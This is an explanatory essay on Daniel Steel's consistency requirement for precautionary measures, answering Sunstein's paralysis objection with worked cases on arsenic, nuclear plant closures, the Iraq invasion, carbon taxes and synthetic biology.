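# Steel's consistency requirement for precautionary measures

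## What is the precautionary principle, and why do critics say it forbids every option?

The precautionary principle is the idea that serious threats can justify protective action before the science is certain. It comes from environmental policy. German policy in the mid-1970s rested on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and in 1982 the United Nations' World Charter for Nature seems to have given the idea its first international recognition. Versions of the principle appeared in at least fourteen international documents by the time the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviewed it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Sunstein also raises the paralysis objection, which holds that the principle forbids every option a regulator has, including the precautions it prescribes, because precautions carry dangers too.

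The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the objection that the principle forbids every option in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He proposes a consistency requirement, under which a version of the principle can justify a precaution only if it does not also recommend against that precaution. Steel focuses on environmental policy, but the same problem arises wherever acting and not acting are both dangerous, and proposals to pause or license the development of advanced AI are a clear case. What the objection gets right, and so what the requirement is meant to fix, depends on which wording of the principle the critic has in mind.

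### Two official wordings

Defenders and critics usually start from the same two texts. One is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), in which governments agreed not to treat scientific uncertainty as grounds for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government that accepts this principle can no longer justify delay by saying the science is unsettled, but it can still decline to act indefinitely, without breaching the text, because a measure costs too much or would not work.

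The other text is from January 1998, when 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published the statement the participants agreed on in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully worked out what causes what. The activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

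Unlike Rio, Wingspread doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, has no proviso about cost-effectiveness, and makes the people who want to go ahead argue the case for safety. Sunstein thinks the reversed burden of proof is the big step, and he calls the rest only mildly more aggressive than Rio. He adds, fairly, that everything depends on what the people with the burden have to show. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* instead emphasizes that under Wingspread measures *should* follow. That seems the better reading of the difference, because Wingspread creates a duty to act, while Rio only removes an excuse for doing nothing.

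### The three parts of a version

Neither text gives an official much help in deciding how strong the evidence of harm from a particular chemical has to be, how bad the harm has to be, or what she should then do.

Steel, like several writers before him, holds that any application of the precautionary principle must specify three things, and he uses an existing name for them, the "tripod". The *knowledge condition* sets how strong the evidence must be that an activity causes a harm. The *harm condition* sets how bad the possible harm must be. The *recommended precaution* is the step that should follow once both conditions are met. A *version* of the principle is one way of specifying all three, so that meeting the two conditions is enough to justify the precaution.

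He gives two sample versions of the principle. In the first, the possibility that an activity might cause irreversible harm is enough to justify banning it. The second requires some scientific evidence that the activity will cause irreversible harm, and the remedy is to switch to an alternative if a feasible one exists. The harm condition is the same in both, but the first version requires far less evidence and has a far harsher remedy, so it applies to many more activities.

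Versions of the precautionary principle can be stronger or weaker in three ways, though people often talk as if there were a single scale. A version gets stronger as it accepts thinner evidence, covers lesser harms, or prescribes tougher measures. These can vary independently, so a version might demand excellent evidence and then ban an activity outright over a fairly modest harm. The measures can also take many forms. Sunstein points out that every regulatory tool has a corresponding precautionary principle, including bans, safety margins, requirements to use the best available technology, taxes and warning labels.

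Steel takes all three parts to be adjustable, with their settings depending partly on the case. So "the precautionary principle" refers to a family of principles, and an argument that refutes one may not refute others.

### The paralysis objection

Sunstein calls the weak versions of the principle sensible. He criticises a strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. To avoid absurdity, he specifies that a risk must reach a threshold of scientific plausibility, so a person's worry alone is not enough. But the threshold is low, and a risk that meets it creates something like a presumption in favour of strict controls.

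The usual complaint about the precautionary principle is that it would bankrupt anyone who followed it, because there are endless improbable dangers and only limited money to guard against them. Sunstein thinks this complaint has some merit but doesn't go far enough. He argues that if following the principle would impoverish a society, the principle also calls for precautions against impoverishment. He therefore objects that the principle gives no guidance at all, rather than that it gives bad guidance.

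Arsenic is the example he works out most fully. During George W. Bush's first year as president, Americans debated how much arsenic to allow in drinking water. The standard was fifty parts per billion, and the proposed replacement was ten. On the worst-case estimate, the looser standard might cause over a hundred deaths a year. Because this possible health risk is scientifically plausible, the strong principle calls for the tighter standard.

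The same principle also applies to the tighter standard, whose cost of more than $200 million a year could kill people in two ways. One involves private wells. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said in 2001 that in parts of the West and Midwest, where arsenic occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion and more, the cost of removing it had already forced water companies to close. Their customers dug wells, and the well water was worse.

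Regulation may also cause deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter magazine treatment of the same argument, notes that richer people and richer societies tend to be healthier. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death in this way range from $7 million to $50 million, with one of the more careful studies at $15 million. Spending $200 million a year would therefore cause nearly 30 deaths at the lowest estimate and four at the highest. Sunstein does not vouch for these figures and grants that the mechanism is disputed, but his argument doesn't depend on them, because the strong principle applies to any plausible possibility of harm.

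So the strong principle recommends against both the looser standard and the tighter one, because people might die under either. Yet the two options are not obviously equal. In the worst cases, the looser standard leads to over a hundred deaths and the tighter one to about thirty, so the tighter standard looks better. If the tighter standard saves only five lives a year, the low estimate (six in the magazine version), it may well look worse. Someone comparing risks could work with either set of numbers. The strong principle cannot use them, because it applies a threshold without comparing the options, and both options are over the threshold.

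The *target harm* is the harm a precaution is meant to prevent, here the deaths from arsenic in public water. A *countervailing harm* is one the precaution may cause or allow, here the deaths from wells and lost income. Other precautions have countervailing harms too. Slow, careful approval of new medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power removes the danger of a nuclear accident but probably means burning more coal.

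The argument has two premises. The first is that the strong principle applies to regulations as well as to the activities they regulate. The second is that in practice nearly every option, including doing nothing, carries some plausible danger to health, safety or the environment. Sunstein says that forgone benefits and substitute dangers "are the rule, not the exception", and he supports this with many cases, including genetically modified crops, ground-level ozone, asbestos substitutes and naval exercises that may harm whales. He chose these cases rather than surveying regulations, and most are large public controversies, which tend to arise because something is at stake on each side. The second premise is probably less true of minor, uncontroversial regulations. But the threshold he attributes to the strong principle is so low that even a small danger is enough to trigger it.

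Sunstein argues that the strong principle gives no guidance, and that many people believe it does only because, for psychological reasons, they overlook some of the dangers. People mind losing what they have more than they mind missing a gain, and they tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference. They focus on hazards that come easily to mind, and neglect both how probable those hazards are and the other effects a regulation will have. A ban on nuclear power, for example, looks like plain caution to someone who is thinking about meltdowns and not about coal.

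### The dilemma objection

A defender might fall back on a weak version of the principle, which Sunstein has already conceded. Steel calls the critics' argument against both the weak and strong versions the dilemma objection. The weak version claims only that uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of serious threats. Critics say this is true but trivial, since no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking a precaution. The strong version requires precaution against any scientifically plausible and serious environmental hazard. Critics call this incoherent because regulations also bring risks of harm, so the principle will often rule out the very steps it recommends.

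Steel's wording of the strong reading is slightly more favorable to the principle than Sunstein's because it includes the word "serious." The difficulty remains, though, because deaths from contaminated well water are also serious.

Critics need both halves of the dilemma to reject every version of the precautionary principle, because the charge of triviality applies only to weak versions and the charge of incoherence only to strong ones. They must also claim that no version in between is worth holding. That is a bold claim, given how many ways there are to set the three parts of the tripod, and Steel contests both halves of the dilemma.

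Steel answers the charge of triviality by treating the weak claim as a constraint on how people make decisions. He calls it the Meta-Precautionary Principle, under which nobody may cite uncertainty as grounds for doing nothing about a serious threat to the environment. It is "meta" because it restricts the rules people may use to choose between policies, excluding those that scientific uncertainty can bring to a halt. It does not itself choose a policy, such as whether the limit for arsenic should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so the principle counts against relying on it where nobody has them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in Steel's defence. Not everyone already complies with the principle. The encyclopedia points to historical cases in which there was some evidence of harm and opponents of regulation used the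 lack of conclusive proof to argue against acting. Sunstein, who called the weak versions a truism, reports a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that no costly steps should be taken on global warming until we are sure it is really a problem. The Meta-Precautionary Principle also rules out any version of the precautionary principle whose knowledge condition is so demanding that waiting for evidence becomes a standing reason to do nothing.

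The charge of incoherence needs a different answer, which Steel looks for in proportionality, the third element of his account, alongside the Meta-Precautionary Principle and the tripod. Proportionality means, roughly, that the aggressiveness of a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. Steel finds this too vague to meet the objection, so he divides it into two more precise requirements. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* favors the less costly of the precautions that can be consistently recommended.

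Efficiency ranks only precautions that have already passed the consistency test, so a measure that fails the test is ruled out however cheap it is. But a precaution's cost can also affect whether it is consistent. If spending $200 million a year on cleaner water might really cause deaths, those deaths are a countervailing harm, and they bear on whether the tighter arsenic standard is consistent.

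## What does Steel's consistency requirement demand?

Steel states the consistency requirement twice in his book, in slightly different words. On page 10 he writes that a precaution must "not be recommended against by the same version of PP" (the precautionary principle) used to justify it. On page 28, as quoted in Munthe's *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification* (2015), he writes that a precaution "should not be precluded by the same version of PP used to justify it".

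"Precluded" is the stronger word. Some versions of the principle have a milder remedy than a ban, such as restricting an activity. If a version like that also applies to the precaution, it recommends restricting the precaution, which counts against using it in full but does not rule it out. So a defender who relied on page 28 could claim that the precaution meets the requirement. The page 10 wording seems the better guide because it fits the problem Steel wants to solve. He describes critics as worrying that a precaution's harms might be enough to trigger the principle, which would then recommend avoiding or substantially restricting the precaution, and on that description either result is a failure.

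### The logical form

Let K be a version's knowledge condition, H its harm condition and R its remedy. The version applies to an activity A if A has a possible effect that meets H, and the evidence that A leads to that effect meets K. It then recommends applying R to A. Call that precaution P. The consistency requirement is:

*The version justifies P only if P has no possible effect that meets H and for which the evidence meets K.*

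The requirement is demanding mostly because it applies the same knowledge condition (K) and harm condition (H) to both the activity and the precaution. Suppose an official bans a pesticide because it might cause irreversible harm. She can't then dismiss a possible irreversible harm from the ban just because it is unproven. If she requires proof that the ban would be harmful, she must also require proof that the pesticide is, and then she may have no case for the ban.

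A measure fails if even one of its effects meets both conditions, because the requirement does not weigh the measure's harms against its benefits. If the harm condition is a single death, a ban that prevents a thousand deaths and causes one still fails, provided the evidence for that death meets K.

A precaution must pass the consistency test to be justified, but passing is not sufficient. The harm it targets must also meet the knowledge and harm conditions, K and H, or that version of the precautionary principle does not apply to the activity. Steel also distinguishes what the principle recommends in a given context from whether people there should act on it, so a precaution that passes might still be wrong for reasons unrelated to precaution.

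The formula is slightly too strict for versions whose remedy has a proviso. For example, one of Steel's sample versions recommends replacing a harmful activity with an alternative if a feasible one exists. If a precaution meets that version's conditions but has no feasible alternative, the version doesn't recommend against it. For bans, phase-outs and serious restrictions, the formula and the page 10 wording are equivalent.

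### What passes or fails

Whether a measure meets the requirement depends on the version of the precautionary principle being applied and on the context. Closing a factory might pass under a version that covers only irreversible harm but fail under one that covers any damage to health. It might also pass in a country that can import what the factory made but fail in one that can't.

Failing the requirement for one measure doesn't refute a version of the precautionary principle, since a version that cannot justify closing the factory may still justify filters on its chimneys. Munthe stresses this and objects that the requirement therefore leaves open which versions anyone should accept. Steel does not settle that question by laying down a standard version. Boyer (2019) points out in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015* that Steel declines to treat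 "catastrophe" as the only right harm condition and adopts no fixed standard of evidence.

### The test as a procedure

An official could apply the requirement like this:

1. Fix the version. Write down the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy, and check that the target harm meets both conditions.
2. List the precaution's countervailing harms.
3. Hold each of those harms to the same harm condition, and the evidence for it to the same knowledge condition.
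4. If none of them meets both, the precaution passes. If any of them does, change the precaution or change the version, and start again from the top.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel advises officials to choose a safety target and define harm as a failure to meet it. They then pick the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives a version of the precautionary principle they can apply consistently. The order matters because a demanding knowledge condition favours inaction, so officials should require no more evidence than consistency demands. Von Schomberg (2006), in *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges*, argues similarly about European Union policy. He ties harm to a chosen level of protection, because words like "serious" and "significant" only start an argument about how serious or significant an effect has to be.

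Most mistakes will probably happen in listing the countervailing harms. The list should include the effects of whatever replaces the restricted activity and leave out harms that would have happened anyway. Steel rejects two ways of shortening the list.

The philosopher Per Sandin suggests reading the precautionary principle relative to whichever danger is salient. Surgeons, for example, give patients antibiotics as a precaution against infection. Heavy use also breeds resistant bacteria, but on Sandin's proposal resistance doesn't count, because infection is the salient danger when the surgeon prescribes. Steel replies that nobody has a good reason to ignore an action's plausible and significant harms when deciding whether to take it. Anyone setting best practice for prescribing antibiotics would want to know about resistance.

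The other appeals to the idea that the duty not to cause harm is weightier than the duty to prevent it. Steel thinks this idea works against a regulator, even though the polluter causes the harm that the regulator is trying to prevent. A regulation is something a government does, so the harms it causes fall under the weightier duty, while protecting the public from pollution falls under the duty to prevent harm.

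It is less clear whether the list should include forgone chances to spend the same money on something else. Kramer and colleagues, who propose their own consistency constraint, count these opportunity costs as harms. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017), a response to their proposal, argues that this has a potentially devastating implication. Counting opportunity costs would also threaten Steel's test, because nearly any precaution that costs money uses resources that could have saved a life somewhere. Under a low harm condition, hardly any costly precaution would pass. A higher harm condition reduces the problem, because the lives that a modest budget could have saved elsewhere usually won't be enough to meet it.

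### Closing nuclear plants after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 100,000 people left their homes. Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors that year and the last three in April 2023. Japan shut down its reactors one after another for inspection, and by May 2012 none was running, although some have restarted since.

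The precaution to test is closing working reactors early, and the target harm is another meltdown. The closures have at least three countervailing harms.

One is air pollution. Both countries replaced part of the lost electricity by burning more fossil fuel than they otherwise would have. Burning coal releases fine particles that cause fatal heart and lung disease. The evidence for this is among the strongest in environmental health, though nobody can say which particular deaths a power station caused.

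Closures can also do harm by raising the price of electricity, because replacement fuel costs money. When bills go up, some people heat their homes less in winter, which is dangerous for the old and the ill. Higher bills also make people poorer. If closures raised a country's electricity bills by $1 billion a year, the disputed estimates that Sunstein collected for arsenic would imply between 20 and about 140 deaths a year. Nobody derived those estimates from electricity prices. They are good enough to make the harm plausible, but not to measure it.

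The extra fossil fuel also adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and so contributes to climate change.

The verdict depends on the version. Here are three that an official might propose:

- **Any deaths.** If there is some scientific evidence that an activity could kill members of the public, stop it.
- **Lost region.** If there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could cause an accident that leaves a whole region uninhabitable for decades, phase it out.
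- **Catastrophe.** If there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity can lead to a catastrophe, phase it out or significantly restrict it. This is a sample version that Steel himself favours, according to Boyer.

| Effect of the closures | Any deaths | Lost region | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | Meets both conditions | Harm condition not met | Probably not a catastrophe |
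| Deaths from dearer electricity | Meets both, on disputed evidence | Harm condition not met | Not a catastrophe |
| Climate change from extra emissions | Meets both conditions | Not an accident | Meets both, if one country's extra emissions count |
| **Verdict on the closures** | **Fail** | **Pass** | **Fail, if those emissions count** |

Under the any-deaths version, the closures fail the consistency requirement because of air pollution alone. Requiring better evidence doesn't change this. The evidence that burning more coal will kill people is stronger than the evidence that any particular reactor will melt down, so a more demanding knowledge condition would exclude the meltdown first, and the version would then give no reason to close the plants. A meltdown might kill far more people than the extra coal, but this makes no difference because both already meet the harm condition.

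Under the lost-region version, the closures pass however many people die from coal smoke. A high harm condition protects a precaution from objections about smaller harms, and here those smaller harms could easily add up to more deaths than the accident. A pass is therefore weak evidence that closing the plants was a good idea. It shows that closing reactors is not self-defeating for someone who cares about losing a region and is willing to act on a plausible mechanism.

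The word "accident" also matters in that version. Without it, an official would have to ask whether rising seas or extreme heat could make a region uninhabitable, and the closures might well fail the requirement. Someone could have a good reason to treat accidents separately, but could also have added the word to get the result they wanted.

The catastrophe version is harder to apply. Steel thinks the effects of climate change can reasonably count as catastrophic, since many millions of people could suffer severe harm. By that standard, a meltdown doesn't obviously qualify, and an official would have to rely on a worst case, such as a large release upwind of a major city. In a review of Steel's book, the philosopher Neil Manson complains that Steel says too little about what a catastrophe is or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This matters here because an official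 who can decide what counts as a catastrophe one harm at a time can reach either verdict.

One country's extra emissions may not count as something that "can lead to a catastrophe", since alone they make very little difference to the climate. But the same is true of nearly any single country's coal plants, so if small contributions don't count, the catastrophe version gives no country a reason to restrict its own coal. An official who uses this version against coal therefore has to count small contributions, including those from the extra coal burned when reactors close. If small contributions do count, which seems right, the closures fail the consistency requirement.

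The closures might pass under this version if the government kept each reactor running until wind, solar or some other low-carbon source was ready to replace it. Most of the extra air pollution and emissions would then disappear, and the remaining effects, mainly the cost, would not be catastrophic. There would be some chance of an accident while the reactors kept running, but that chance would also exist if the government did nothing, so it is a limitation of the slower closure and not one of its effects. The slower closure would also do better under the any-deaths version, although it could still fail because of its effect on prices.

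### The 2003 invasion of Iraq

Steel's example of a measure that the precautionary principle can't justify is a preemptive war, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. He says that if no version of the principle can consistently recommend the invasion in those circumstances, then the principle cannot justify it.

The condition is demanding because the invasion has to fail under every version, and there are a great many. But a precaution can be shown to fail without checking each version if one of its harms is at least as severe as the target harm and at least as well supported by evidence. Any version that the target harm triggers then applies to the precaution too, because the precaution's harm meets every threshold that the target harm meets. Adjusting the knowledge condition and the harm condition makes no difference. This is also why better evidence couldn't make the nuclear closures pass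 under the any-deaths version.

The case for invading Iraq was that it had weapons of mass destruction and might use them or pass them to terrorists. The evidence for the weapons was thin and turned out to be wrong, while there was overwhelming evidence that an invasion would kill a great many people, as there is for nearly any invasion of a large country. So if the harm condition is something like thousands of deaths, the invasion fails the consistency requirement whatever the knowledge condition is.

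A defender could set the harm condition higher, such as at a nuclear or biological attack on a city. Deaths from ordinary fighting wouldn't meet that condition. But if Iraq had such weapons, invading it could have led to their use. A government about to be overthrown has little left to lose, and its arsenal could fall into other hands in the chaos. Anyone who thought the weapons existed, and feared that Iraq would use them unprovoked, had at least as much reason to fear that Iraq would use them when attacked. So the invasion appears to fail the requirement under this version too.

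That argument is fairly strong but not a proof, because it assumes that the harm condition measures the severity of harm. A version of the precautionary principle could instead single out a particular kind of harm, such as an attack on American soil, and the invasion might then satisfy the consistency requirement.

Boyer raises a different difficulty, that Steel's positive case for the precautionary principle rests on the history of environmental and health policy, but Steel applies the principle to war without a comparable argument. Someone who thinks the principle doesn't extend to war will agree that it can't justify the invasion, but for a reason unrelated to consistency.

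### Other requirements with similar names

The European Commission's 2000 Communication on the precautionary principle also includes a guideline called "consistency", with a different meaning. Under that guideline, a precautionary measure should be comparable in scope and nature to measures that officials have already taken in similar cases. Steel's requirement instead takes the version of the precautionary principle that justifies a measure and applies it to the measure's own harms.

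Von Schomberg explains that the Commission wanted a consistency guideline because the EU treaty commits European institutions to a "high" level of protection without defining it, which leaves them broad discretion. Consistency and a companion guideline against discrimination limit that discretion and help stop governments from passing off trade barriers as precautions. This rationale applies whether or not precautions have harmful side effects.

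A measure can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose regulators ban one food additive but allow another that poses the same danger, with equally strong evidence. The ban breaches the Commission's guideline, but it passes Steel's test if it has no serious side effects. If a government closes every power station above a certain level of accident risk, it follows the Commission's guideline. But each closure might fail Steel's test under the government's own version of the precautionary principle, because the replacement source of electricity could also cause serious harm.

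Steel's requirement is also different from the logical consistency of a rule. A rule is logically inconsistent if it contradicts itself, or if nobody could accept it along with other principles that they have good reason to accept. The philosopher Martin Peterson makes the second kind of charge, claiming to prove that every serious formulation of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. If he were right, the rule itself would be defective, even if no precaution taken under it had side effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply that Peterson assumes decision-makers can list and rank every possible outcome and estimate how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, while the principle is mainly for situations where they can't.

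The any-deaths version isn't logically inconsistent in this sense. It recommends both closing the reactors and not closing them, so it is useless for that decision. But it can recommend taking a poisonous toy off the market without also recommending against it, as long as nobody would die without the toy.

Efficiency applies only to precautions that have passed the consistency test. If a fast and a slow phase-out of nuclear power both pass under some version of the precautionary principle, the more efficient one is whichever costs less. Steel adds that officials shouldn't compare costs in a way that makes scientific uncertainty grounds for continual delay. Otherwise a government could put off both phase-outs forever while it waited for better estimates.

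The closest equivalent to efficiency in European law is the principle of proportionality. The term is another source of confusion, because Steel uses "proportionality" for consistency and efficiency together. As von Schomberg describes it, the European principle requires officials to choose the least onerous of the appropriate measures available, and to ensure that the disadvantages are not disproportionate to the aims. The second requirement calls for weighing a measure's harms against its benefits, which neither consistency nor efficiency does. European courts have not read the principle as forbidding bans. The Court of Justice, for example, upheld the EU's precautionary withdrawal of certain antibiotics from animal feed.

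## How does the requirement answer the charge of paralysis?

The paralysis objection depends on a claim about every precaution that is true of only some of them. The claim is easy to miss in the usual statements of the objection, so it helps to write the argument out:

1. A strong version of the precautionary principle recommends against any activity that meets its knowledge condition and its harm condition.
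2. Precautions are activities too, so the version applies to them in the same way.
3. Whenever an activity meets both conditions, the precaution against it also meets them.
4. So whenever the version recommends a precaution, it also recommends against that precaution.
5. So the version gives no guidance.

Lines 1 to 3 are premises, and the other two follow from them. Steel accepts the first two premises but denies premise 3, that whatever triggers a version of the precautionary principle against an activity will always trigger it against the precaution too.

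Premise 3 covers all cases, so one counterexample refutes it. Steel's counterexample has to use a version of the precautionary principle that demands serious action on incomplete evidence, because critics would call a version trivial if it only required cheap action against well-proven dangers. The counterexample also needs a precaution whose own harms aren't bad enough to trigger that version of the principle.

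Steel can't get a counterexample to premise 3 from the strong principle that Sunstein criticises, because its thresholds are so low that the premise is close to true of it. Steel can grant this. He objects that critics generalise from this one version to every version that isn't trivial.

### Climate change and a carbon tax

Steel's counterexample uses the catastrophe version, which has a low knowledge condition (a plausible mechanism) and a high harm condition (a catastrophe). Greenhouse gas emissions easily meet the knowledge condition, because the evidence that they warm the planet goes far beyond a plausible mechanism. They meet the harm condition if severe harm to many millions of people is a catastrophe, as Steel thinks it is. So this version recommends phasing out emissions or significantly restricting them.

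One way to do that is a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that makes fossil fuels more expensive and so reduces their use. The tax would fail the consistency requirement if there were a plausible mechanism by which it could lead to a catastrophe. Steel cites estimates that an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, and he sees little basis for calling that an economic catastrophe. The tax therefore meets the requirement, and premise 3 is false.

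The cost figures have to be for a tax high enough to count as a significant restriction, because nobody can defend a strict tax by citing the cost of a mild one.

More recent estimates are similar. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimated that limiting warming to 2°C would leave world output in 2050 between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent lower than under existing policies. For 1.5°C the range was 2.6 to 4.2 per cent. In the same models the world economy at least doubles between 2020 and 2050, so even a 4 per cent loss means reaching the same income a year or two later. The modellers assumed that governments would begin coordinated action by 2025, which they didn't, so the real cost will probably be higher.

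The estimated loss would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion. The Cato Institute (2022), a think tank generally sceptical of climate regulation, notes that world income fell by about 15 per cent in the Great Depression, and calls this a history-shaping loss but not an existential catastrophe. The panel's highest estimate is less than a third of that, and it refers to slower growth rather than a fall in income.

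The same article also raises a difficulty for Steel. It reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that 8.6°C of warming, far more than anyone expects this century, would reduce income by 16.5 per cent. His model puts the loss from three degrees at only about 2 per cent, roughly what it would cost to prevent the warming. Many economists think his figures are much too low. But if they are right, and if we measure catastrophe by lost output, climate change probably isn't a catastrophe either, and the version doesn't apply to emissions.

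Steel counts climate change as catastrophic because of how many people could suffer severely, which seems a better measure than lost output. But then he has to judge the tax by the same measure, and an output figure alone isn't enough to do that.

A critic could use Sunstein's argument that regulation kills people by making them poorer. Two per cent of today's world output is more than $2 trillion a year. At $7 million to $50 million per death, the range Sunstein collected, a cost of $2 trillion would mean between 40,000 and nearly 290,000 deaths a year. Over a few decades that could add up to millions, and this version of the precautionary principle requires only a plausible mechanism. Burning less coal would also save lives, probably more than would be lost to higher energy prices, but the consistency requirement doesn't let an official weigh the lives saved against the lives lost.

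The critic's calculation is shaky because it relies on disputed estimates drawn from the cost of American regulation. The people affected would also still be richer than people are now. A government can return the revenue in equal payments to everyone, which would leave most poor households better off because they use less fossil fuel than rich ones. So the tax probably passes the consistency requirement, at least if the government returns the money. Steel's cost figure is good evidence that the tax wouldn't cause an economic collapse, but whether it causes widespread hardship depends more on its design.

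A version of the precautionary principle that has to meet Steel's requirement doesn't demand climate action whatever the consequences. Some critics think the principle does, and Project Syndicate's *Precautionary Absurdity* describes it as requiring action "regardless of the cost", with no room for cost-benefit analysis. But banning all fossil fuels from tomorrow would stop tractors, fertiliser plants and food deliveries, and millions of people could starve, so the catastrophe version recommends against the ban. It probably also recommends against cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which some opponents fear would have disastrous side effects. The same version can still recommend a carbon tax.

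### Raising the evidence threshold

Steel rejects the other answers that earlier defenders of the principle gave to the objection. A common one is to add a *de minimis* rule, under which the principle applies only to dangers supported by a fixed amount of evidence. This removes far-fetched dangers from both sides, but Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own harms meet the threshold. The evidence that coal smoke kills people would meet any reasonable threshold, so the rule doesn't help an official who wants to close nuclear plants under the any-deaths version. It also doesn't answer Sunstein, because the version of the principle he attacked already included a threshold of plausibility.

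Steel's knowledge condition is a threshold of evidence too, but he lets it vary from case to case and doesn't expect it to prevent contradictions by itself. Someone still has to check the precaution's harms. In the climate case the evidence threshold is low, and the tax passes because of the high harm condition.

A threshold can also exclude too much. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, pose a puzzle for the principle's defenders, who must find a plausible version that a de minimis rule wouldn't invalidate. The difficulty may arise because the principle is meant for dangers with thin evidence, and a threshold removes these dangers first.

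Wareham and Nardini (2015) defend a more elaborate threshold in *Policy on Synthetic Biology*. They think synthetic biology, the design and construction of new organisms and biological parts, could bring both unprecedented health benefits and catastrophe. Their "precautionary paradox" is that whatever anyone does, there is some chance of a highly improbable cataclysm, so the precautionary principle seems to lead to crippling inaction.

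In their answer, people first deliberate about how probable a danger has to be before it matters, and agree to disregard anything less probable. Experts then estimate the probabilities of the harmful outcomes by a Bayesian method, starting with an initial probability and revising it as evidence comes in. If the agreed threshold is one in a million, regulators can ignore a disastrous escape from a laboratory that experts put at one in ten million, but the principle applies if they put it at one in ten thousand.

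This is a good answer to the paradox as Wareham and Nardini describe it. Choosing the threshold is partly a question of values, so deliberation is a sensible way to do it. But Steel's objection to de minimis rules still applies, because the threshold excludes improbable catastrophes without resolving conflicts between two fairly likely harms. Restricting synthetic biology could cause deaths by delaying new medicines, and on Wareham and Nardini's own view of the benefits, the chance of that is far above one in a million.

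The probabilities are also a problem. Wareham and Nardini describe the applications of synthetic biology as essentially unpredictable. If so, the initial probabilities will be little more than guesses, and there won't be much evidence to correct them.

A single threshold would also ignore how bad the outcomes are. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, and it seems wrong to treat it like a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. People could agree on a lower threshold for worse harms, but that would be close to Steel's adjustable conditions.

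### Exempting the precaution

Other replies reject premise 2, that the principle applies to precautions in the same way as to the activities they restrict. Sandin, for example, proposes counting only the salient danger, which lets a surgeon prescribing antibiotics ignore bacterial resistance. Steel sees no good reason to ignore it. He also objects that the proposal helps the critics, who already complain that people fixate on one threat at a time, because it would make that fixation part of the principle.

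Steel considers a more charitable reading, on which the conflict is about the scale of the decision. One prescription adds almost nothing to bacterial resistance, while a general practice of prescribing adds a good deal, so a rule could favour the prescription and oppose the practice. Defenders could reply that every decision rule faces this problem, but the objection also arises within a single decision. A hospital deciding what to prescribe for all its surgical patients faces risks of both infection and resistance, and critics say the principle recommends both for and against the antibiotics.

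The appeal to negative duties, meaning duties not to cause harm, is another attempt to exempt precautions. Steel answers that a regulation is itself something a government does, which seems right for the cases he has in mind, such as restricting a toxic chemical. His answer is less convincing when a company holds back its own product, because the company is only refraining, and any harm that follows does seem to fall under the weaker duty to prevent harm. Even then, the harm still counts, though for less, and the company could hardly ignore millions of people who needed the product to stay alive.

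### Appealing to proportionality

Some defenders reply that critics treat every precaution as a ban, when proportionality also allows labels, taxes and safety margins. Steel agrees that these measures are available but says the objection applies to any precaution whose harms are serious enough to trigger the principle, which can include mild measures. The proposed arsenic limit, for example, banned nothing but could still have driven people to more dangerous wells.

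Choosing a milder measure often helps, because milder measures usually have milder side effects. But the usual statements of proportionality compare the precaution only with the threat, and don't cover how an official should treat the precaution's own dangers. Steel's consistency requirement is meant to cover this.

### Gardiner's restricted maximin rule

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead limits the principle to cases where it can't go wrong. He starts from the *maximin* rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. On its own the rule can be absurdly cautious, so Gardiner restricts it. As Steel reports the proposal, it recommends a precaution when four conditions hold:

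- nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes;
- the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe;
- the precaution costs very little;
- every alternative might end in catastrophe.

Gardiner treats this as the core of the precautionary principle and hopes to extend the principle from there to harder cases. Steel doubts that this is possible, because the four conditions make the decision so easy that rules which normally conflict will agree. One such rule is *minimax regret*, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best achievable outcome is smallest.

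Here is an example with made-up numbers, where each entry is the loss from an option:

| Option | If the activity is harmless | If the activity is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cheap precaution | 1 | 1 |
| Expensive precaution | 600 | 600 |

Suppose the choice is between going ahead and taking the cheap precaution. Maximin favours the precaution because its worst loss is 1, against 1,000 for going ahead. Minimax regret favours it too, because the largest avoidable loss is 1 with the precaution and 999 with going ahead.

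If only the expensive precaution is available, maximin still favours it, because losing 600 is better than losing 1,000. But someone who takes the precaution might find that the activity was harmless and regret losing 600, while someone who goes ahead can regret at most 400, the difference between 1,000 and 600. Minimax regret therefore favours going ahead. Steel argues that the easy case doesn't show which rule to follow in the harder one.

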